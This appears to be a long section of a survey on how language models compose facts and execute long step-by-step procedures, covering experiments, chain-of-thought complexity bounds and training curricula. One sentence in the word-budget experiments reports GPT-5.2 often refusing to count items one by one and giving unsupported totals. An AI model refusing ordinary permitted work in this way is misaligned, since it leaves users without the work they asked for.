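Two-hop questions are harder to interpret than multiplication because the combined fact may have appeared in the training data. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a method that translates each layer's numbers into the words they most resemble. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they detected no trace of the director, so the model apparently connected the film directly to the year.

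*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested models on questions chosen to rule out such direct connections. GPT-4o combined the two facts 92.8% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, and 7.6% of the time when it didn't.

Experiments with invented people avoid the problem of shortcuts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained models on facts about 100,000 such people but left some of the people out of the two-hop training questions. The models could name an omitted person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they almost always failed when a single question asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

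Models usually fail after the first lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises evidence that they often find the intermediate person or thing, but later layers don't use it. In an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024), copying the numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one fixed up to 66% of the failed questions. In those cases, the models knew the second fact but reached the intermediate answer too late to look it up. Kohli and colleagues solved a similar problem by running the same layers repeatedly.

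In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (October 2026) solved this problem by changing only the training data. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on a world of 200 entities and 20 relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but the two-hop examples used only 95% of the facts. The model's accuracy stayed near zero on questions that combined two of the remaining facts.

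The researchers suspected that the model failed on held-out two-hop questions because of where the relations appeared. In the question "Barack, wife, born in", the relation "born in" comes third, but in the single fact "Michelle, born in, 1964", it comes second. So they added a second copy of each single fact with a meaningless token at the front, which moved the relation into third place. After long training, the model answered all the held-out two-hop questions correctly, although the added data contained no new two-hop examples.

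The fix worked only if the facts already used in two-hop examples also appeared in the new format. When Venuto and Venuto reformatted only the held-out facts, the model still failed on them. It also failed, even on familiar facts, when they removed the two-hop examples. The model had therefore learned a rule for combining facts, but it could apply the rule only to facts that resembled those in the two-hop examples. This is less serious than memorising answers, and better training data can correct it, at least in a small world. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy was still short of 100% when training ended, and Venuto and Venuto didn't test longer chains.

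Models seem to learn slowly from ordinary text how to combine facts, even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year, and asked when one person in the second group was born. No model reliably did better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

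## The case that models know the steps and slip in carrying them out

A model that fails at long multiplication may never have learned how to multiply. Sinha and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation by designing a running-total task that leaves the model almost nothing to learn. They predicted that models would still fail once the task got long enough. If they are right, failing at a long task doesn't prove that a model can't reason, although other researchers had drawn that conclusion from failures on long puzzles.

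### Keeping a running total

The prompt starts with a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. Every run pairs the words with new random numbers, so a model can't rely on memory.

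Sinha and colleagues tried this on two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% step accuracy would take 69 turns to reach that point. In both families, larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step.

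Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

Some of the recorded failures were formatting errors rather than wrong sums. Replies broke the required format in around a tenth of the samples, and more often with Qwen3-8B, which tended to write out sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" where the rules allowed only the total.

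### Why accuracy falls along the way

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history is about equally long whatever that share is. So if accuracy at turn 100 is below its starting level even when every earlier answer is correct, the added length lowers accuracy. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes lower it as well.

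Step accuracy disregards earlier mistakes, so the model doesn't lose points just for continuing from a planted one. (It would lose points for noticing the mistake and returning to the true total, but that's unlikely when it has to answer immediately.)

Both effects showed up. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a list full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

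If that's right, hiding old answers should help, and Gemma 3 12B did stay accurate for more turns when its context held only the most recent ones. This works for a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs from the past, but it wouldn't work for a task that depends on something from 80 turns ago.

Self-conditioning, in which old mistakes make new ones more likely, is different from carrying an old mistake forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time without thinking. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. The count was never wrong in 20 runs. Serval then altered one count in the model's history so that it was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued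 from the wrong number, still adding one correctly each time. When every later message also stated the correct count, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

Scoring each part separately also showed failures that a single score would have mixed together. The error rate for flagging repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards, while the count stayed perfect. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in every run, but the sums were about as accurate as before. Adding a list of the codes already seen, which should have helped, also made the count go wrong in every run.

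Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using other researchers' notes on why AI agents had failed. They estimate that something like it played a part in 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because they are based on cases in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, and an agent might also repeat a mistake because it can't find an alternative.

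### What thinking changes

Developers train thinking models, often with reinforcement learning, to reason in writing before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Self-conditioning persisted in Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step, so writing out the steps isn't enough to prevent it.

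They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the test setup deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn from scratch. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. It's hard to see how a model could do the task that way, since if it didn't use its last total, it would have to add up all the earlier numbers again.

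Thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before producing a new one. In the Game of 24, where the aim is to make 24 from four numbers, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong solution and to 25% with two. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than about six percentage points, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition mathematics. Seeing a wrong solution generally still lowered models' accuracy when the prompt said outright that it was wrong.

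A wrong solution to the same problem may mislead a model more than an old total does, because the model can reuse parts of it. Cheng and colleagues found that new attempts at the Game of 24 resembled the earlier wrong ones. So thinking seems to prevent self-conditioning in running totals, but it doesn't do so in every task, even within the Qwen3 family.

Thinking made an even bigger difference when models received many words in one turn and had to give only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested could manage more than six words, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The strongest thinking models got much further:

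| Model | Steps in one turn | Error rate per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The last column shows the error rate that would leave 80% of answers correct at that length if no mistake were ever repaired.

Slips can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 failed when given four words at once. With one word per turn and a correct history, it was still nearly perfect at turn 100, so four steps should have been easy. It apparently had no reliable way to do several steps in one pass. This suggests limited depth or shallow learning. Shallow learning fits better because, as Sinha and colleagues note, adding up a list is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it in one pass, and four numbers shouldn't need many layers.

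They also had models multiply two-by-two matrices instead of adding numbers. Multiplying a list of these matrices is probably outside TC0 if the list can be any length. Without written reasoning, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices. Thinking helped a great deal here too.

### When the prompt spells out the whole procedure

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used a finite-state machine instead of the running total. This is a set of named states with rules for moving between them. For example, the action "red" might lead from "cat" to "desk". The prompt lists every rule, and the model receives one action per turn and names the new state. With four states and five actions, the best of the Qwen models tested reached only about 50% accuracy. In the smaller models, per-turn accuracy declined over time, as it had with the running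 total.

The number of rules mattered less than how they were arranged. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still perfect after 50 steps with 40 states and two actions, but it was right only about half the time with two states and 40 actions, which also makes 80 rules. Samiei and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble finding the right rule among 40 that look alike. If so, its mistakes come from looking up the rule rather than tracking the state, whereas in the running-total task, lookup by itself was nearly perfect. Accuracy also collapsed when the model was given two actions per turn, unless it could reason in writing.

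In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) wrote out every step of each arithmetic procedure in the prompt. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results, as in S5 = S4 / S2. They gave 55,000 of these problems, with 5 to 95 steps, to 15 open models, including Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Letting steps use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent ones, lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points.

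Many failures involved stopping too soon or not answering at all. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points, and more outputs listed too few steps. Models hardly ever gave a correct answer after a wrong one.

The prompt may have caused some of these failures, because it told models both to show every step and to output only the answer. Panda and colleagues scored the first answer a model gave, even if it came before any steps. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B answers 12, correctly works through the steps to reach 8, and then repeats 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often answered without showing any steps.

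Longer procedures could also contain much harder steps. Repeated multiplication produced numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and models scored about 35 percentage points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the error rate per step. A constant error rate that leaves 63% of answers correct after 5 steps would leave only about 0.015% correct after 95. The actual figure was far higher, at 20%, probably because the average combines strong models with some that rarely succeed at any length, and easy operations with hard ones.

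Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code by mixing four numbers over 64 rounds. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and pass the four numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, it produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that it finished, a success rate that would require about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a code, although some of these were development runs that were cut short.

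The most common mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order for the next round. Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and returned the majority answer. The failures still came overwhelmingly from passing the numbers along. If the first copy mixed up the numbers, the run failed even when every calculation was correct.

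Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Without it, the model usually started looping or stopped within the first 24 calls. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that deleting old reasoning protects against self-conditioning, but the tasks require different information from earlier steps. Continuing a sum takes only the latest total, while MD5 also requires knowing which round comes next and where each number belongs. The earlier reasoning no longer helped when Pai and Xian moved the same words into the model's visible messages.

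Newer commercial models also do worse on longer practical tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of using ordinary computer programs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes long, and no model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of another model's involved losing track of earlier work or building on an earlier mistake. Both tests also require planning, so we can't tell from them how much of the decline comes from execution alone.

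### Whether "execution" explains the failure or renames it

Because Sinha and colleagues supply the plan and the knowledge, any failure on their task counts as an execution failure by definition, but that doesn't explain why the model fails. Samiei and colleagues found much the same pattern and concluded that models only imitate following a procedure. The two groups disagree partly about what it means to "know" a procedure, and whether a model does if it can do every step but can't keep going for 50 of them.

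The account makes a testable prediction that a model that has learned the procedure should still be accurate late in a run if its earlier answers are correct. The very large models were. But a model that only matches familiar fragments could pass this test too, because every turn of a running total is the same small fragment.

A better test is to give the model a shorter task in an unfamiliar form. If it knows the procedure and only slips in carrying it out, it should make fewer errors when there are fewer steps. GPT-3 failed such a test when Dziri and colleagues moved it from 3-by-2-digit products to the shorter 4-by-1-digit ones, so findings about running totals may not hold for multiplication.

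Repeating a step several times can also help separate the explanations. Random slips should differ between attempts, so a majority vote should remove most of them. If the model has learned something wrong, it should tend to make the same mistake every time. In the MD5 experiment, voting removed nearly all the arithmetic errors, which suggests they were random. In the running-total task, voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B. Its mistakes may have been more consistent, or the wrong totals already in its context may have misled every attempt in the same way.

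Some mistakes follow a pattern. In seven long MD5 runs, the model skipped rounds, typically jumping from round 39 to round 48. Pai and Xian point out that the missing rounds are the second half of a block of 16, and that the model seems to treat the block as finished. Calling this a slip in execution is accurate but obscures that the fault is specific and repeatable.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, blame the design of the transformer instead. In their main test, a model must rearrange up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Across 12 models, accuracy fell to 50% when the shortest solution took between 19 and 31 swaps. They argue that attention spreads more thinly as the written reasoning gets longer, so each new step is less reliable. Extra training on 5,000 worked solutions improved a model with 8 billion parameters by only 0.9 percentage points,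 which they take as evidence that training can't remove the limit. This training result is weak evidence about transformers in general, since it comes from one small model and a small set of examples.

The models also had to find the swaps themselves, so the test mixes planning with execution. Guo and colleagues found many execution errors in failed attempts, such as misplaced items and wrongly applied swaps. But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 50% at 29 swaps. When Sinha and colleagues told it which numbers to add, it could add more than 100 with at least 80% accuracy. The tasks differ, but swapping two neighbours doesn't seem harder than looking up a number and adding it. Giving R1 the list of swaps and asking only for the final order would show how much of its failure comes from having to find the swaps.

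## What writing out the steps buys and what it costs

DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add four numbers at once, while R1, its thinking version, could add more than 100. R1 has no more layers than V3, but it writes out its work and reads it back. If limited depth is why models fail on long chains, writing out the steps should help, and theorists have proved that it removes the depth limit. They have also proved, for simplified transformers, that the model must write more as the task grows.

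### How writing adds depth

A model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer, so a 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run a calculation through up to 96,000 layers in sequence.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to imitate any circuit. Its transformer writes each gate's output as one token. To compute "x₂ and not x₁", it first writes the value of "not x₁". On the next pass, attention fetches that token and x₂, and the small network at the end of the layer combines them. Each gate is equally easy to compute however deep the circuit is, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The position encodings store the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own set of weights.

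In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) construct a transformer that uses one set of weights for all input lengths. It simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each written token records one step of the machine, including which way it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, then finds the last time the machine was there. The proof assumes idealised attention, in which a head gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest. It also needs small changes to the masking and to how the layers rescale their numbers.

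What a transformer of fixed depth can solve then depends on how much it writes:

| Tokens written for a prompt of N tokens | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log N | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About N | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, such as following five cups |
| About N² | Reachability |
| Any fixed power of N | Every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm, and no others |

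The last row includes circuit evaluation and Horn-SAT, which even transformers whose depth grows logarithmically probably can't solve in one pass. But a fixed power of N could be N¹⁰, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

Li and colleagues proved the result in the second row. If a model writes ten yes-or-no tokens, it can write only 1,024 different chains. A wider circuit can check all of them at once and take the answer from the one the model would have produced. The result is about growth, though, so a few written tokens can still save a particular model some layers.

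The table shows a real gain only if TC0 is smaller than the classes listed below it, which rests on conjectures. Chen and colleagues prove a gain for one task without relying on those conjectures. An L-layer decoder can't compute their composition of L functions unless it is very wide, but a narrow one-layer decoder can do so by writing L tokens. As before, the proof guarantees the difference only for prompts far longer than any real one.

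Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that small transformers with four or five layers can solve systems of linear equations and evaluate arithmetic expressions by writing out steps that look like ordinary mathematics, in a number system small enough for each number to be one token. For arithmetic, each line does one operation and copies everything else, as in (2 + 3) × 4 − 1, then 5 × 4 − 1, then 20 − 1, then 19. Because of this copying, an expression with 100 operations and no brackets takes about 10,000 tokens. When Feng and colleagues trained transformers on these and two other tasks, accuracy without written steps was mostly below 60%, while models that saw enough worked solutions learned to write correct solutions.

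Worked solutions also give a model more to learn from, so a better score doesn't show that depth was the problem. Li and colleagues separated the two effects using a task of tracking five shuffled cups. Some models wrote the running result after every shuffle and read it back. Others had to predict the same results in training but never received them as input. Only the models that read their results back did well. The rest mostly scored about 20%, which is chance with five cups.

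The content of the steps also matters. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning did no better than one that answered at once. Each dot gives the model another pass through its network but no new result to work from.

### At least one token per lookup

Peng and colleagues accept that a short chain of thought probably gets around their theorem about composing two functions. They also proved a bound for longer chains. The prompt lists the values of a function f, and a one-layer model has to apply f to a starting value k times in a row. According to their Theorem 2, the number of tokens it must write is at least proportional to

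√(n/Hdp)

The proof shows that this overhead grows with the number of lookups, not the size of the list.

The proof replaces the model with two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a list of n entries. All of Alice's entries point into Bob's list and all of Bob's point into hers, so the chain switches lists at every lookup. For each token the model writes, both compute the attention sums for their own entries and exchange them, as Faye did with Xavier. That takes 2H(d+1)p bits per token. One message can finish one token and begin the next, so they need about as many messages as the model writes tokens. (Peng and colleagues use two messages per token and count two lookups as one, which puts their argument off by a factor of two. Sharing messages repairs it.)

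Complexity theorists have studied this problem, called pointer chasing, since the 1980s. With k messages it's easy, because each message only has to name the next entry. With fewer, Alice and Bob must exchange at least about n/(1000k) bits, apart from a small correction. Now suppose the model could do k lookups with clearly fewer than k tokens. Alice and Bob would then need fewer than k messages and at most about 2k × Hdp bits, which is impossible if

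2k × Hdp < n/(1000k)

or, after rearranging, if k is less than about √(n/Hdp)/45. Peng and colleagues choose k = √(n/Hdp)/100, which is safely below that. A chain of this length therefore needs about k tokens, one per lookup. Shorter chains also need about one token per lookup, and for longer ones the guaranteed number stops growing. The square root is only the length of the longest chain for which the proof guarantees the full price.

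For the GPT-3-sized layer with Hdp = 196,608, Peng and colleagues' choice of k reaches ten lookups only when each list has about 200 billion entries. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gets a cleaner result by assuming hard attention, in which each head picks the single best-matching position instead of averaging over many. The paper proves that a one-layer model with any number of heads and any precision then needs exactly k tokens for k lookups if the list is long enough.

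With one head, a list of more than 2k entries is long enough for the argument to work. A hard-attention head works like a ranked list of guesses, such as "f(1) is 7" or "f(3) is 2", and returns the first guess that is true. An opponent makes up f as the model generates tokens. Each token reveals one entry, so the first k − 1 tokens reveal at most k − 1 entries. The opponent never uses the same value twice and never points back to the start, so the revealed entries can't form a loop that would let the model skip ahead. At least one link in the chain is still missing, and the opponent can fill it in at least two ways that lead to different answers.

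A model with more layers can do several lookups per token, so neither result shows that real models need a token for each lookup. If a model could reliably do ten lookups per token, it could follow a chain of a thousand in 100 tokens.

### When every part of the prompt matters

For some tasks, extra layers don't help as much. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds on the length of the chain of thought for hard-attention transformers with any fixed number of layers, in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. Their simplest example is parity, which asks whether a string of N bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing the running parity after each bit. They proved that any chain of thought these models use to solve parity must grow at least in proportion to N.

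The proof fixes some of the input bits in advance so that the attention heads attend to those bits. Each number inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than N, fixing a few more bits determines every token in the chain and the answer, while most of the input can still change. But changing any single bit changes the parity, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

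The same method gives linear bounds for finding a median, computing the middle bit of a product and deciding reachability. How close a model gets to the bound depends on its procedure. Multiplying two N-bit numbers takes about N² tokens by the schoolbook method, but Amiri and colleagues found a way to do it in about N log N using the Fourier transform.

They also trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits and left out some of the running results. The models still succeeded when they wrote about every third result, but not when the gaps were much longer. This suggests models can shorten a chain by a constant factor, but only up to a point.

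Hard attention may make parity look harder than it is, because an attention head that can't average has trouble counting. Some transformers with ordinary attention can express parity in a single pass, although training rarely finds such a solution for long strings. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention allows much shorter chains that models can also learn.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use a different simplification, the bounded attention prefix oracle. Imagine cutting the text in two at any point. The right-hand part, which produces the next token, receives only two things from the left:

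- a summary of a bits, which the left-hand part prepares without knowing what is on the right
- b individual tokens, which the right-hand part selects

The model has to answer correctly wherever the cut falls, and a and b can't grow with the text. Parity is easy under these rules because the summary only has to record whether the left-hand part has an even number of 1s. Majority, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, is hard because the summary would have to include a count, which takes more bits as it grows.

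When the model writes a chain of thought, the same limits apply to each token it produces. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of tokens must still grow at least in proportion to the input for majority, triplet matching and reachability. In triplet matching, the model must determine whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, make a multiple of a given number. For reachability, the number of tokens grows with the number of links in the network.

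For majority, the proof fills most of the left-hand part with decoy bits, arranged so that the model always selects decoys. The remaining bits can be set in more than 2ᵃ ways, each with a different number of 1s, so at least two settings produce the same summary. The proof then picks a right-hand part that creates a majority of 1s with one of these settings but not the other. The model receives identical information in both cases, so it writes the same token at every step and reaches the same answer. Each written token may require more decoys, and the prompt has room for enough of them only if the chain is short compared with the prompt.

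A plain chain of lookups takes far fewer tokens. In this model, one pass cannot do k lookups in a list of n entries if k keeps growing with n, but writing k tokens is enough. The latest token identifies the next entry, so the right-hand part can select that entry directly and ignore the rest of the list. Ten lookups in a list of a million entries take ten tokens. Computing a majority doesn't allow skipping input this way, because any bit might change the result.

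Parity takes one token under the rules of Tomlinson and colleagues, but under hard attention the number of tokens needed is at least proportional to N. Both models are simplifications, so neither set of bounds automatically applies to real transformers.

### What happened when models had fewer words

Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on majority, triplet matching and reachability, using problem sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 questions per size. With reasoning off, or at the smallest reasoning budget Gemini allows, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the questions grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, and its token use rose roughly in proportion to the problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, but got only about 75% of the larger majority questions right.

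They then turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to reason in its answer in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect scores even at size 101. Written reasoning helped little on the majority task, because the model often refused to count the 1s one by one or gave a wrong total without counting.

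These results fit the theory but don't test the bound. The proof for majority shows only that the model needs at least roughly n/(2²ᵃ⁺² × b) tokens. At n = 101, that is about six tokens if the summary has one bit (a = 1) and the model selects one token (b = 1), and less than one token if the summary has three bits. Fifty words may also be too few simply because nobody can list 101 items in 50 words.

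### A thousand shuffles, three ways

Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 shuffles of five cups, one per token, and asks where the leftmost cup ends up.

A model can answer in one pass by merging the shuffles, as in a construction that Merrill and Sabharwal published in 2025. This construction needs 45 layers for a chain of this length. Many large models have that many, but a chatbot that hasn't been trained on a great many such sequences would probably have to guess.

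If the model writes out the cup's position after every shuffle, each token depends only on the current position and the next shuffle. With 5 positions and 120 possible shuffles, a table of 600 cases covers every possible step, and one layer is enough in principle. But the model now needs 1,000 passes in sequence. For each attention head, reading the prompt takes about 500,000 comparisons between tokens, and writing 1,000 more tokens adds 1.5 million. If the model uses ten tokens per shuffle, as it might when writing in sentences, this adds 60 million comparisons instead. Writing more tokens also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. To be right 90% of the time without correcting anything, it can make only about one mistake in 9,500 steps.

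The model can also write a short program that loops through the shuffles. The program might take 60 tokens whether there are a thousand shuffles or a million, and a computer runs it almost instantly with practically no risk of an error. The program can read the list of shuffles from a file, but if the list is only in the prompt, the model has to copy it into the program, which takes another 1,000 tokens. Copying is easier than tracking the cup because no copied shuffle depends on the one before, but one miscopied shuffle can still make the answer wrong.

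| Method | Layers | Tokens written | Extra cost if the chain doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 45 | 1 | 4 layers |
| Written out | 1, in principle | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 tokens |
| Program, list in a file | Enough to write the program | About 60 | Almost none for the model |
| Program, list in the prompt | Enough to write the program | About 1,060 | About 1,000 tokens |

Amiri and colleagues also suggest using tools to avoid long chains of thought, but they didn't test any. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, the model had tools and still failed often, because it had to carry the intermediate numbers from one call to the next. A single program that does the whole calculation stores those numbers as it runs.

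### From an impossibility to a price

A transformer can imitate any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their survey of these results. Its fixed number of layers then doesn't prevent it from doing anything an ordinary computer can do. The remaining limits are on how much the model has to write, and some of them have little to do with transformers. If a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, no transformer can solve it with a chain of thought of polynomial length, because running the transformer would itself be such an algorithm.

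For tasks that do need more tokens as they grow, any fixed token limit eventually becomes too small. Tomlinson and colleagues draw this conclusion about training models to reason more briefly. Cutting every chain by 30% may work at all sizes, but a 500-token cap fails once a task needs more than 500 tokens. Longer chains also take more computation per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Once the chain is much longer than the prompt, doubling its length roughly quadruples the computation for attention.

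## Whether training on short chains can teach long ones

The constructions in the earlier sections prove that a transformer with suitable weights can follow long chains, but training also has to find those weights. Short examples might make it easier to learn from long ones. They might even replace long examples, so that a model succeeds on chains longer than any it was trained on. Researchers call this length generalisation, and it is harder to achieve.

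### Why long chains alone teach so little

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task that combines facts in the prompt with facts the model has to learn. Suppose the prompt includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. A model can work out when John plays only if it has learned that quarterbacks play football.

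In their k-fold composition task, both kinds of fact are shuffles of n elements. The prompt lists k shuffles, σ₁ to σₖ, which change with every question. Another k shuffles, π₁ to πₖ, stay the same throughout but never appear in the prompt. Starting from an element x, the model has to compute

σₖ(πₖ(…σ₁(π₁(x))…))

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this by the doubling trick when k is a power of two, so 16 steps take five layers. But the hidden shuffles are hard to learn from questions and final answers alone.

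Suppose a half-trained model has a guess for every hidden shuffle, and its guess for πᵢ is right for mᵢ of the n elements. A formula in the proof implies that its accuracy exceeds random guessing by

(n − 1)/n × the product of (mᵢ − 1)/(n − 1) over all k hidden shuffles

If there are 11 elements and each guess is right for six of them, each factor is one half. The model's accuracy then exceeds chance by about 0.09 percentage points at k = 10 and by a thousandth of that at k = 20, which takes about a million times as many examples to detect. If the guess for one shuffle is right for only one element, which is the average for a random shuffle, the advantage is zero even if every other guess is perfect. Partial progress therefore barely changes the model's accuracy and provides almost no signal for training.

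Wang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound using statistical queries. A statistical-query learner chooses a quantity and receives its average over all possible examples, correct to within a set tolerance. It never receives individual examples. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is similar because it averages each weight update over many examples. An average over M examples is typically off by about 1/√M, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large amount of data.

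Wang and colleagues prove that if all the examples have the full length k, any learner of this kind needs at least n^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of at most n^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to k. Either the computation or the number of examples therefore grows exponentially with the chain's length. About kn log n examples contain enough information to identify the hidden shuffles, but averages are a poor way to extract it. They describe the link to gradient descent as heuristic, because the theorem allows the worst possible errors in the answers to queries, whereas the errors in real training are random.

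### Building up from shorter chains

The exponential growth in training requirements disappears when training includes shorter chains. Wang and colleagues first train on single steps, where the other hidden shuffles can't mask a wrong guess about one of them. This teaches the first layer all the hidden shuffles. They then train on chains of two, four, eight and so on up to k, and each stage teaches one more layer to join two shorter stretches. The number of examples needed grows roughly as k⁴n⁶, so doubling k multiplies it by 16. Without the shorter chains, doubling k would square the lower bound.

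An easy-to-hard training schedule like this is called a curriculum. Wang and colleagues prove that mixing all the lengths from the start also works. Until a layer has learned its part, its output contains no useful information, so the layers above it hardly change. The layers therefore still learn in order, from lowest to highest.

The proof makes this easier than it would be in practice by fixing some weights in advance and giving each length its own output weights. But Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on 100,000 examples with one, two or four steps, and it learned the four-step task, while a transformer trained only on four-step examples did not. The successful training in both the proof and the experiment still included full-length chains, so the short chains made long ones learnable but didn't replace them.

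### What each extra hop costs

Yao and colleagues measured the cost for single-pass answers to their questions about invented people. This table shows how many training questions of the target length were enough for at least 80% accuracy:

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations | 500 people, with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 | |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
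| 4 | 80,000 | 2 million | 100,000 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, but they base this on only three lengths. They also tried only a few dataset sizes, so the true threshold for four hops in the larger world is known only to lie between one and two million. The data needed grows more slowly than the number of possible questions, which rises 20-fold with each hop in that world. The share of possible questions the model needed therefore fell from half at two hops to an eighth at four.

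The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the number of lookups. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples, although it still had to do four lookups.

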